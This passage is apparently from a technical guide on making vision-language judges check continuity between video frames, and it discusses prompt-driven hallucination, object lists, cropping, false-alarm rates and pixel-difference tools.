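These findings apply only partly to frames, because a judge comparing two frames has no fluent answer to sway its score. Its only text is the rubric and perhaps the video prompt. The more likely problem is that it credits the clip with whatever the prompt describes, so it may report a dog because the prompt mentions one. The prompt in the running example doesn't mention the windows, so the judge can't take them from the text, but relying on text could still make it use the images too little to count them. A simple test is to send a few requests with the second frame blacked out, and a judge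 that still gives the woman's clothing a 4 should not be used to score continuity.

### Making the judge look

A separate background criterion is the simplest remedy, and the worked prompt already has one. It makes the judge write something about the house, and it keeps a good score for the dog from hiding a bad one for the house. The planted-fault results suggest that naming more qualities will also make the judge react to more harmless changes. Anyone adding criteria should therefore include some frame pairs with no fault and check that the judge doesn't report one.

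Having the judge list the objects before scoring makes it more likely to count them. This works best when the list is specific. If the number of windows changes between frames, "a house with windows" fits both, so the list needs a detail such as "three windows, two upstairs" to show the change. If the judge lists the objects in frame 1 and then checks frame 2 against that list, it may simply confirm the list. Using a separate request to list the objects in each frame avoids this.

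However, the lists shouldn't replace the images. *Leveraging Textual Compositional Reasoning for Robust Change Captioning* (2025) found that model-written descriptions often lose fine differences, especially when a scene has several similar objects or the viewpoint changes. A house with three similar windows is one such scene. It is safer to treat a mismatch between the lists as a reason to look at both frames again.

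Prompts that force a judge to inspect each input have had modest success with written answers. Lee and colleagues made judges break the task down and examine the question, image and answer in turn before giving a score. On their overall reliability measure, where 1 is perfect, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini from 0.612 to 0.645. LLaVA-Critic-7B barely changed, and a plain instruction to check everything made it worse. Zou and colleagues had more success by making the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image, then compare them with the corrected version, which improved accuracy by up to 9.8%. This method has no obvious equivalent for frames, because the judge can't redraw a faulty frame before scoring it.

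#### Cropping

Cropping helps with details that are too small to see. The missing button is about 3.5 pixels across when the whole frame is shrunk to 448 pixels wide. If a program first crops out a region 480 pixels wide and shrinks that to 448, the button is 14 pixels across.

Choosing the region to crop is difficult. A program that crops around the main objects will show the woman and the dog clearly but miss the house. A grid treats every part of the frame equally, and a 4 × 3 grid gives 12 pairs of crops, but each pair is another chance for a false alarm. In the screenshot tests, Claude Opus 4.7 reported a difference in 0.4% of identical pairs. At that rate, about 5% of unchanged frames would have at least one false alarm. GLM-4.6V-Flash reported a difference in 24.2% of identical pairs, which would put a false alarm in 96% of unchanged frames. Video frames would probably be worse than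 screenshots, because leaves and shadows move.

The judge should receive crops as extra images alongside the full frames, which it needs to locate each crop. Drawing a box on the frame is a poor substitute. Boxes changed the scores given by both older and newer judges, and Huang and colleagues found that distractions tied to the edited region tended to reduce judges' agreement with people.

#### Measurements from other software

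Ordinary software can find some changes that a judge misses. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair of screenshots only after a program had confirmed the change by comparing pixels. Subtracting one screenshot from the other therefore detects every change in their benchmark, including the 59% that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed. The judge is useful for assessing whether a change matters, which subtraction cannot do.

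For a clip with a fixed camera, a program could subtract frame 1 from frame 2, group the changed pixels into regions and send crops of each region to the judge. The judge would no longer have to find the missing window itself. The crops would show the window along with the woman's arm and the dog's tail, and the judge would only have to decide which changes follow from the request. When the camera moves, every pixel may change, so the program must first align the frames. Alignment errors will then appear as false differences, particularly around objects close to the camera.

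An object detector could count the windows instead. If it counts correctly in 95% of frames and its errors are independent, both counts will be right in about 90% of pairs of frames, so a mismatch should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic deduction of points.

If these tools give the judge a similarity score such as "0.97", the score could pull its rating up, as printed ratings did in Shalankin's tests, even though a value that high would be normal for a frame with one missing window. A location and a pair of crops give the judge something to examine without suggesting a rating.
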